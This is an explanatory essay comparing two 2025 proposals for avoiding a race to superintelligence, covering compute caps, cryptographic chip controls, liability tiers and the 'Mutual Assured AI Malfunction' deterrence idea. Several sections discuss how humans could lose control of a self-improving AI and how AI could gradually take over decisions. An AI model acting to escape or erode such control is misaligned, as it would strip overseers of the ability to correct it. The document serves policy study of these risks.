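# "Keep the Future Human" and "Superintelligence Strategy": two 2025 proposals for avoiding a race to superintelligence

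## What are the two proposals, and what do they agree on?

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, and some officials in Washington have urged the United States to do so before China does. "Keep the Future Human" and "Superintelligence Strategy", both published on 5 March 2025, describe this race as a danger to everyone in it but propose opposite ways to avoid it.

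Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that humanity should not build AI that acts on its own and matches the best humans across the full range of tasks, let alone superintelligence. He wants governments to enforce this by capping the computing power used for any AI system, holding developers of the most dangerous systems legally liable for harm, and regulating other systems according to risk. Companies would keep building what he calls Tool AI, which stays under human control because it lacks, or has reliable limits on, at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

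In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that states will not leave the race when asked. They expect rivals to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at dominance, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They would also keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, while states continue to compete in chip-making, drones and the economic use of AI.

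### Authors, dates and readers

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He was the institute's executive director when the essay came out, and its *Our people* page now lists him as president and CEO. The essay grew out of a paper he released in November 2023, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. Aguirre writes in the acknowledgments that the opinions are his own, not the institute's official position, but compatible with it.

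*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. When the paper came out, Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI; he now leads AI work at Meta. The paper was published on Wednesday 5 March 2025, and TechCrunch covered it that day in *Eric Schmidt argues against a ‘Manhattan Project for AGI’*. Hendrycks and colleagues posted the longer "expert version" to a preprint server on 7 March and revised it on 14 April.

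Aguirre writes for the general public. He begins with a primer on neural networks, addresses the reader as "you", and advises sceptics to try the newest models before making up their minds. Hendrycks and his co-authors write for officials. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* recommends the expert version to policy professionals. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the fund's director, Varun Krovi, describes the paper as "a call to action" that policymakers must carry out.

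### The terms

A modern AI system is a neural network, a set of billions or trillions of numbers known as weights. Developers train it by giving it a task, scoring the result, and adjusting the weights to raise the score, repeating this a huge number of times. A network learning to recognise images outputs a probability for each possible label, and each adjustment raises the probability of the right one. Running the network to get an answer is called inference. Developers don't write the system's behaviour line by line, and they often learn what a model can do only after training it. Both texts describe AI systems as "grown" rather than designed, and much of their concern about control comes from this.

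Training and inference both use compute, which can mean either the computation or the chips that supply it. Computation is measured in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication, and its rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Aguirre estimates that training a leading model took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP as of early 2025. He illustrates the scale by imagining all of humanity doing one sum every five seconds without a break. Eight billion people would need about 200 million years to reach the lower figure and two billion years to reach the higher. Running a model at the speed a human reads or writes takes, on his very rough estimate, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and models that reason at length before they answer need hundreds or thousands of times more.

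The two papers use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, differently. Aguirre objects to the usual definition, "human-level AI", because people differ so much from one another and because AI is already far better than them at some things and worse at others. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of top human experts. No single person meets that standard. He asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know combined into one person who never tires and works for less than the minimum wage.

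Hendrycks and colleagues would rather drop the term "AGI". They see no clear point at which AGI has arrived, because AI models in 2024 could solve hard physics problems but still miscount the r's in "strawberry". They watch instead for three specific abilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and AI research that runs without people. The difference matters in practice because Aguirre's prohibition begins at AGI, whereas the sabotage they describe targets any project that bids for dominance, whether or not its product counts as AGI.

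Both proposals treat AI research done without people as the most likely route to superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors, which then design their own. If one AI could do world-class research at 100 times human pace and its owner ran 10,000 copies, they would in theory match a million researchers working nonstop. Bottlenecks would remove much of the gain, but even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Aguirre describes the same loop as self-improvement and judged in March 2025 that its early stages had begun.

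The first state to reach superintelligence would gain a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all others. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from a smaller advantage that leaves other countries' nuclear deterrents intact. A monopoly would come from a capability that defeats those deterrents, such as a way to track every missile submarine or a working missile shield. Aguirre calls much the same thing "decisive strategic advantage".

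### A race nobody can safely win

Both proposals rest on a dilemma that they describe in almost the same way. A state close to superintelligence could lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or keep control and become a danger to every rival. Other governments therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

Aguirre reaches the dilemma by listing four ways a race can end. Agreement or outside force may stop it, one party may win and then stop the others, the racers may destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several of them may reach superintelligence at about the same time. Racers have the second ending in mind, but he thinks they have not followed it through, because the winner would also have to shut down everyone else's programme. He is scornful of the possible means. He argues that using new weapons would mean war, that cyberattacks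 would escalate into war, and that the idea of an AI talking rival powers into quitting is "magical thinking". The last ending is no better, since it leaves either the AI systems in charge or several hostile powers with enormous capabilities.

Both proposals expect rivals who see this coming to act before it happens. Aguirre expects them to start small, by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories. Hendrycks and colleagues cite precedents from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These cases show that governments and thoughtful people consider preventive attacks, but they are weaker evidence that states carry them out, since the United States did not attack and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet,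 the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is a better precedent. Neither text reports a case of one state sabotaging another's AI project. Both argue from incentives, which affect only governments that believe superintelligence is near.

### Losing control

Those racing to build superintelligence would probably lose control of it. If people start a full-speed recursion with the best safeguards that existed in 2025, Hendrycks and his co-authors write, "losing control is highly likely and the default." They argue that safeguards on existing systems are only moderately reliable, and that developers cannot repeatedly rehearse the later stages of a recursion because a failed rehearsal could itself be catastrophic. They add that thorough human review would help, but would slow the machines to human speed, which a government in a race would be very reluctant to accept.

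A race also makes leaders willing to accept more risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the tolerable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who dread falling behind a rival would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of an AI.

Aguirre makes a stronger claim, that no human institution could reliably control superintelligence, however careful it was. He asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works at a hundred times the boss's speed, and then a fern in charge of General Motors. The fern analogy rests on Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds, roughly, that a controller needs as many settings as the thing it controls has ways to vary. Aguirre says the conclusion "approaches a mathematical fact", but concedes in a footnote that the formal results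 are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. The analogy does not settle whether some carefully built system could defer to people much slower than itself. The narrower claim, about a rushed recursion with weak safeguards, is easier to defend and is enough for the case against racing.

People can also lose control gradually, without any AI seizing it. "Keep the Future Human" describes a chief executive or a military commander whose AI gives such good advice that the human's job shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". In "Superintelligence Strategy", an officer clicks "accept, accept, accept". In both accounts, people hand over authority without ever deciding to, because a competitor who relies on AI will beat one who does not.

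### The case against a Manhattan Project for AI

Both texts argue against an existing proposal. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The idea also had support in the administration. According to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project".

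Hendrycks and colleagues describe what the plan would involve. The government would use emergency powers to send AI chips to a compound in the desert and staff it with top researchers, a large share of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites would easily spot the compound. Because the project's stated aim would be a strategic monopoly, China would have a strong reason to disable it, and the compound would be easy to attack.

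"Superintelligence Strategy" also maps the possible outcomes of a US project to build superintelligence as a tree. It branches on whether China sabotages the project, which side pulls ahead if it doesn't, whether the leader keeps control of AI that is recursively improving itself, and whether that controlled process yields a superweapon. The branches end in escalation, human extinction, the crushing of the United States or the crushing of China, and the project's backers want only the last. Even a project that escapes sabotage, stays under control and yields no superweapon ends in escalation, because China will have seen the United States try to build one. The paper calls extreme escalation the "typical" outcome, but the tree gives no probabilities, so the word reflects the paper's judgement of how China would behave.

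Aguirre agrees that a Manhattan Project for AGI would likely be attacked, and writes that no institution in the world could host one without inviting an attack. He also remarks that the commission gave surprisingly little justification for making the project its headline recommendation. His more basic objection would hold even if no rival interfered. Such a project makes sense only if AGI gives power to the state that owns it, and he thinks AGI would absorb power instead. If humanity lost control to AI, the United States government would lose control of the United States as a result of its own project.

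Both proposals oppose a state's open bid to build superintelligence first and exclude everyone else. Neither objects to heavy spending on AI as such. Aguirre notes that companies were already spending tens of times what the original Manhattan Project cost.

### Chips as the new uranium

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and "Keep the Future Human" makes the same comparison. Chips are easier to control than software, which can be copied across borders almost for free. The chips that train leading models are physical, expensive and very hard to make. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that etch them, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces the vast majority. Compute also closely tracks ability, with "Superintelligence Strategy" citing a correlation of more than 95 percent between the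 compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

In one respect chips are easier to police than uranium, because their makers can build the controls in. A chip can estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it, block connections to chips that are not on an approved list, and stop working unless an authority renews its licence. Both texts compare this to remotely locking a stolen iPhone. Aguirre admits that the uranium analogy is weak in one way, because chips, unlike uranium, become more useful every year as algorithms improve.

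"Keep the Future Human" would apply this control to everyone, including the superpowers, as its main means of stopping anyone from building AGI. "Superintelligence Strategy" would use it mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, while the great powers go on buying them in bulk.

The agreement between a campaigning physicist and a trio that includes a former head of Google is partly independent confirmation, but the authors move in overlapping circles and read the same literature. Both texts quote Alan Turing's line about machines that would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and both thank Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn for their help. Tegmark chairs the institute that Aguirre runs, and Tallinn sits on its board.

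The two proposals disagree about whether states can agree not to build superintelligence or can only deter one another from building it. Aguirre thinks that China and the United States could each conclude that nobody can control superintelligence, and then bind themselves to limits that AI chips would help verify. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that militaries want the capabilities such a treaty would ban, and that restraint will last only as long as each side can wreck the other's project.

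## How would Aguirre's plan stop AGI from being built?

Aguirre calls his plan a Gate closure. It would eventually need an agreement between the United States and China, but individual governments could start most of it on their own. He separates AI that governments must prohibit, mainly runaway superintelligence, from AI they must manage. A prohibition has to be international, because a company could escape a local one by moving. National law could manage powerful general-purpose AI, which already exists and varies in risk.

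Aguirre's plan has four measures: compute accounting, compute caps, liability and risk-based regulation. The caps are meant to stop superintelligence. A ban needs a clear limit that inspectors can check, and a maximum number of operations provides one. But compute is only a rough guide to what a system can do, which is only a rough guide to how risky it is. Aguirre concedes that a cap probably wouldn't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless governments set it quite low. He relies on liability and regulation for AGI instead. A company could lawfully build AGI once it had shown that the system was safe, and he hopes that companies would wait until they could show this.

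### Counting compute

The first measure is to track compute. A standards body would define how to measure it, and developers would report the totals for any model that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in operation. They would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and later attach cryptographically signed figures to each output. Aguirre very roughly equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100 of the newer B200s, which would cost about $5 million.

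Appendix A of the essay explains which computation counts toward a model's total. The developer starts from something the model has produced and traces back every computation that could have changed it, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If another AI produced some of the training data, the compute behind that AI counts too. The total for a small model that learned from a larger one therefore includes the larger model's total.

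The tracing stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, and training runs that people judged and discarded don't count. Laboratories could exploit both exceptions. A laboratory could run experiments totaling several times the cap and report only the run it kept. It could also have staff edit the data between one model and the next to reset the count, so the standard would have to specify how much editing counts as significant.

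This measure is the closest to current practice. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required similar but less detailed reports. Anthropic now publishes some figures voluntarily, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes how it divides its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, for auditors to check. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat. They want to measure the compute used for research rather than the total used to build one model, but an error of that size would hardly matter for a cap set in powers of ten.

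### The caps

The second measure sets two hard limits on computation. No model could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to produce an output, including the computation used to train it, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. No existing model had reached the 10²⁷ FLOP limit when Aguirre wrote.

By Aguirre's rule of thumb, 10²⁰ FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100s, or 10,000 B200s costing about $500 million. A cluster running at that rate would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days. A real training run would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

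The speed limit still leaves room for a great deal of AI labour. Copies of a model that work together count as one system under Appendix A, because each can affect what the others produce. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to work at human reading speed, the limit would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies. For models that reason at length, the range is ten to a thousand. The recursion that "Superintelligence Strategy" describes, with 10,000 copies each working at 100 times human pace, would need at least 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten times the limit. The limit would therefore rule out the fastest kind of recursion, but a company could still run a few hundred AI researchers around the clock.

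### Liability

Regulation takes time; the European Union's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years to go from proposal into force. People can already sue AI developers for harm, so Aguirre wants legislators to strengthen that right while regulators draft their rules.

His third measure would classify creating and operating AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that also covers keeping wild animals. Liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove fault. It would also be joint and several, so victims could recover the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Aguirre thinks ordinary liability is too weak because many companies contribute to an AI system and none of them fully understands how it works. Lawsuits also take years and tend to end in fines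 too small to matter to a giant company. He would make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could order a developer to stop training or running a dangerous system.

Developers could return to ordinary, fault-based liability through safe harbours for AI that is weak (below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow, or passive, or that comes with a guarantee of safety and control. A model isn't passive if a modest modification would let it act on its own. This condition is important because a little extra software can turn a chatbot into an agent. For each safe harbour, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, to an agency or an accredited auditor.

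The safe harbour for low compute is easier to qualify for, because the developer only has to supply credible estimates. Aguirre does not set an exact threshold but says it should be at most a tenth of the caps, so no higher than 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The larger the disaster, the less well liability works. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and after a loss of control there might be no court to sue in. A company that expects AGI to make it the richest in history may accept the risk of bankruptcy. Prison would worry its executives more, but they would face it only if they were grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct, so prosecutors would again have to prove fault. Aguirre writes that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, and he expects regulation to take over.

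### The risk tiers

The regulation in the fourth measure sorts AI systems into five tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, which Appendix D defines.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
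| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a permanent kill switch and other specified safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Prohibited unless an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

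RT-3's requirement for a guarantee would be the main barrier to building AGI. Aguirre defines a guarantee as the probability of a given failure, together with a reason to believe that figure. Engineers publish such figures for other safety-critical machines. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, but he says such proofs so far work only for quite short programs and simple properties. Until the methods improve, the requirement would amount to a moratorium on AGI.

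The tier also starts below AGI as he defines it, which requires performing at the level of top human experts. A general model must match human experts across a broad range of tasks to count as strong in intelligence. He lists OpenAI's o3, announced in late 2024, as strong in intelligence and the older GPT-4 as strong in generality. An agent built on a model like o3 could plausibly have fallen into RT-3 in 2025.

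Models whose weights anyone can download would get no exemption, and regulators would assume that users will remove any safeguards they can. Aguirre would also move some narrow systems, such as an AI with expert knowledge of virology, up a tier.

### Enforcement in the chips

Aguirre's proposed chip controls rely on cryptography. Each AI chip would hold a secret key and use it to sign messages to a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip. To locate a chip, the governor would send it a message and time the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. Timings from several stations could be combined to find its position.

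Each licence would cover a certain amount of computation, like credit on a prepaid electricity meter. If that amount is small, the governor can shut down a running model by withholding the next licence. The system could require signatures from several governors, so that rival countries would share the power to shut models down.

The list of approved connections would limit the size of a cluster, because training a large model currently needs very fast links between chips. The chips could also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used in a training run.

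Aguirre says that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version, but that a lasting one would need changes to later generations. Governors would measure how much computing a chip does without access to the data or the model, but he still expects objections about surveillance and admits that the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation. Cheaper hardware is another problem, because the same performance costs about 30 percent less each year. A fixed threshold would therefore cover smaller and smaller clusters and might eventually cover consumer chips.

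### From a US pause to an international agency

Appendix B gives an example of how this could begin. The US government would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would go to every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. American officials would urge other countries to do the same and warn that the pause might end if they refused. At first the pause would have disrupted companies very little, since nobody had yet trained a model that large. The warning protects the United States from stopping alone, but it also lets any country that prefers a race end the pause.

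Within about a year, companies would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chipmakers would have to add the controls. Any tightly linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from its governor.

The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that stayed out. Finally, the chips would report directly to the agency, and members would write the limits they agreed with it into law. The agency could lower the cap to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe.

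The sequence assumes that China and the United States have each decided they don't want superintelligence. Aguirre acknowledges this and concedes that outsiders have a poor record of stopping a great power from developing a technology it strongly wants.

### What Tool AI would still offer

*Keep the Future Human* argues in its chapter on Tool AI, "Engineering the future", that people would lose "surprisingly little" by going without AGI. Many of the most impressive systems, including those that recognise speech, play games or make scientific predictions, are narrow and use far less compute than the caps allow. Physicists and biologists could use such tools without being replaced by them. Developers could also combine several limited components into one highly capable system, as long as people could understand how the parts worked together.

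Keep the Future Human acknowledges that delaying AGI has one real drawback, which is that cures for diseases would take longer. It argues that nearly everyone could still enjoy any benefits unique to AGI if it were built later, whereas nobody could undo a disaster. But patients who die during the delay would miss those benefits.

Tool AI would bring its own dangers. It could impersonate people on a large scale, displace workers over a period of years, feed each user content designed to be addictive, or help someone design a chemical weapon. Aguirre's answer on whether society could manage such tools is "a clear...maybe", and only while they stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. The US government would run an "Apollo project", rather than a Manhattan Project, to develop secure chips, provably safe software and AI for science.

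Tool AI may be hard to keep separate from AGI. Aguirre notes that greatly increasing an AI's autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two. He suspects that developers may struggle to build a very general and capable AI that can't easily be made autonomous. He suggests training models with a deliberately limited ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do. Companies earn money from agents that plan and act, so either restriction would depend on the liability rules and licences.

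### Better algorithms

A cap on compute becomes less effective as developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. Aguirre cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold a year. If the same held for the most capable AI, he writes, a limit "would not be a useful one for very long". The finding is consistent with *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which gives a halving time of nine months for image classification.

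Newer estimates of efficiency gains in general AI are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A result that took 10²⁷ FLOP when the essay was published would need about 2×10²⁶ FLOP by December 2026, 21 months later, at the older, slower rate, and about 4×10²⁵ at the faster one. To stay equally strict at the faster rate, the cap would have to fall tenfold about every 15 months.

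In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the cap. If those models also ran at no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, they would fall within the loosest compute safe harbour that the essay allows, and Anthropic could have avoided strict liability for some of the most capable AI in the world by filing an estimate.

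Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about existing law. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that such a low threshold would burden smaller developers. He puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If he is right, those models are already close to the cap.

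Developers may also be counting less compute than Aguirre would. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the Anthropic figure includes the later stages of training, and calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements based on verifying compute. It is unclear whether the figure also includes the compute used to train larger parent models and to generate training data with AI. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that one Claude model may have learned partly from a bigger one, and uses a figure of 3×10²⁶ FLOP for one of Anthropic's largest models. Adding that to a model just under 10²⁶ gives about 4×10²⁶. On those numbers, fuller accounting would take the smaller model out of the safe harbour but leave it well below the cap.

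None of these models is superintelligent, so the cap hasn't yet failed at its main purpose. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model will need about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, which the cap would forbid. The agency could also lower the limit, but its members would have to agree each time, and a lower limit would apply to more companies and smaller clusters.

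A cap might slow algorithmic progress too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from advances that help more as compute grows, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that pattern continues, developers under a cap would gain less from new ideas of this kind. But Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on very small models and extrapolated upwards. A developer working just under 10²⁷ FLOP also already has enough compute to benefit from such advances, so the result is more reassuring about small, hidden projects than about the leading companies.

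Compute is also an unreliable measure of what a model can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Later training through trial and reward can produce such gains. A cap on total compute would at least count that later training, unlike a limit on the first stage alone. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished model's abilities and of how far AI is building its own successors.

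Aguirre foresaw that compute might become "largely irrelevant" and that governments would then have to regulate by risk or capability. His tiers already do that, since RT-3 applies to any system strong in all three properties, however little compute went into it. As algorithms improve, his plan depends more on those tiers. They would take the longest to enact, and they require safety guarantees that nobody yet knows how to give.

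## Would the threat of sabotage stop a race to superintelligence?

MAIM can begin without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals already have a motive and the means to stop a bid for superintelligence, and that a government that understands this won't make one. The motive, which Aguirre also describes, is that rivals are in danger whether or not the winner keeps control of its superintelligence. Promises wouldn't help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes wouldn't reassure Russia.

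The size of AI projects makes them vulnerable to sabotage. Leading developers fill very large data centres with billions of dollars' worth of chips, which give off so much heat that the data centres are hard to build underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying such a site would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface. Rivals could interfere throughout construction, and spies and hackers could still get in afterwards. A government seeking dominance should therefore expect to lose its project before completing it.

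The motive for sabotage is stronger the further ahead the first state would be. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, observe that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could steal American models to keep up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. With the tenfold speed-up that "Superintelligence Strategy" considers, six months of research would equal five years at the old pace.

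Mazarr, a deterrence expert, doubts that any state will face such a moment. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the American policy research organisation RAND, he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make the products. If he is right, rivals would have less reason to attack, but MAIM would also be less necessary.

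Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a standoff and "not advocating" attacks, but they do advise states to make the threat credible, including by developing ways to disable rival projects. They forecast this standoff and also advise states on how to make it safer. A state could accept either the forecast or the advice without the other.

### The escalation ladder

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities, which could include threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a chance to back down, and each further step shows that the attacker is serious. Both sides would need to understand the ladder beforehand,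 so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

Several other measures would make the standoff more stable. Governments would tell each other which kinds of AI project they would not tolerate, and revise those limits as the technology changed. They would build data centres far from cities, as Cold War planners did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspectors, eventually helped by AI, would check that a data centre was serving ordinary customers and not running a recursion. Joint off-switches would let rivals halt a dangerous project without attacking it.

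The other two parts of the strategy are nonproliferation and competitiveness. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect model weights from theft, and AI companies would build in safeguards against misuse. To stay competitive, the United States would make more AI chips at home, since it depends heavily on Taiwan for them, and secure its supply of drones. It would also write laws for AI agents and prepare for economic disruption from automation. Nonproliferation conflicts with MAIM because measures that keep thieves away from a model can also keep out the foreign spies on whom MAIM relies. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want AI projects to reach the highest level of cybersecurity.

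### When would the threat deter a bid?

This reference's own simple example shows how reliable sabotage would have to be. Suppose that a successful bid is worth *g*, a sabotaged bid is worth −*c*, and holding back is worth zero. If sabotage works with probability *s*, a bid is worth (1 − *s*)*g* − *sc* on average, so the threat deters it only when *s* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *c*).

If *g* is 100 and *c* is 10, sabotage has to work more than about 91 percent of the time to deter a state. If *c* is 1,000, a penalty closer to nuclear retaliation, about 9 percent is enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that deterrence depends on whether an attack only wrecks the project or does much greater harm to the state behind it.

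RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr think the penalty would be very small. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival destroy it. In the example, that puts *c* close to zero, so sabotage would have to be almost certain to work for the threat to deter.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage could come close to that. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises described by the essay's author, David Abecassis, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued, but more slowly. Such exercises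 reflect their designers' assumptions, so they are weak evidence of what real attacks would do. But repeated attempts are a serious problem for MAIM. If sabotage has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each attempt, a state that makes five attempts has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

A state could raise *c* by threatening other things its rival values, such as parts of the rival's economy or armed forces. Deterrence theorists call this punishment, as opposed to denial, which only makes the project likely to fail. MIRI argues that MAIM would probably need punishment to work, and that punishment is much more likely than denial to lead to war.

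Sabotage can also stop a project that the threat failed to deter. With *g* at 100, *c* at 10 and *s* at 80 percent, a bid is worth 12 on average, so a government that cares only about the average goes ahead, but its bid still fails four times out of five. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protecting its project and might choose a less risky route than recursion. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it gives up much of the original promise that states would be deterred from starting one.

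### Can rivals see a recursion coming?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that monitoring chips and data centres reveals too little about AI progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model developed at comparatively low cost, partly through better algorithms. A government that counted only chips could miss such an advance or raise a false alarm. Arnold imagines China buying chips for a national cloud service, and the United States attacking because it mistakes the purchases for a surge towards superintelligence.

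Closer spying would be difficult because at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some across several sites, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. An agent monitoring a project may look just like one stealing its secrets. Both governments would also have good reason to spread false information about their progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM relies on visibility more than restraint or defence would, because its threat depends on a government recognising the right moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks. Nobody has observed a full recursion,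 so neither estimate has been tested.

Compute also looks like a poorer guide than it did when the proposals came out, because Kaplan has since disclosed how little of it some of Anthropic's leading 2026 models needed. Rivals also need to know what a data centre is being used for, since the same chips can run AIs that answer customers' questions or AIs that do research. With the job logs that Dean and Larsen propose, auditors could tell research from other work, but only if the company let them see the logs.

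MAIM is supposed to let a state demand inspections by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat is believable only if the state can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspections to tell. The state could instead threaten targets it can already see, including ordinary data centres, but this would amount to blackmail over projects that might be harmless.

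### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks has proposed treating thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time between the violation and a possible superweapon. Companies also automate research gradually, so a laboratory could use a tactic known as salami slicing, handing a few more tasks to AI each month without ever giving its rivals an obvious reason to attack.

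Hendrycks and Khoja think that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO member to shoot, and that uncertainty restrains it.

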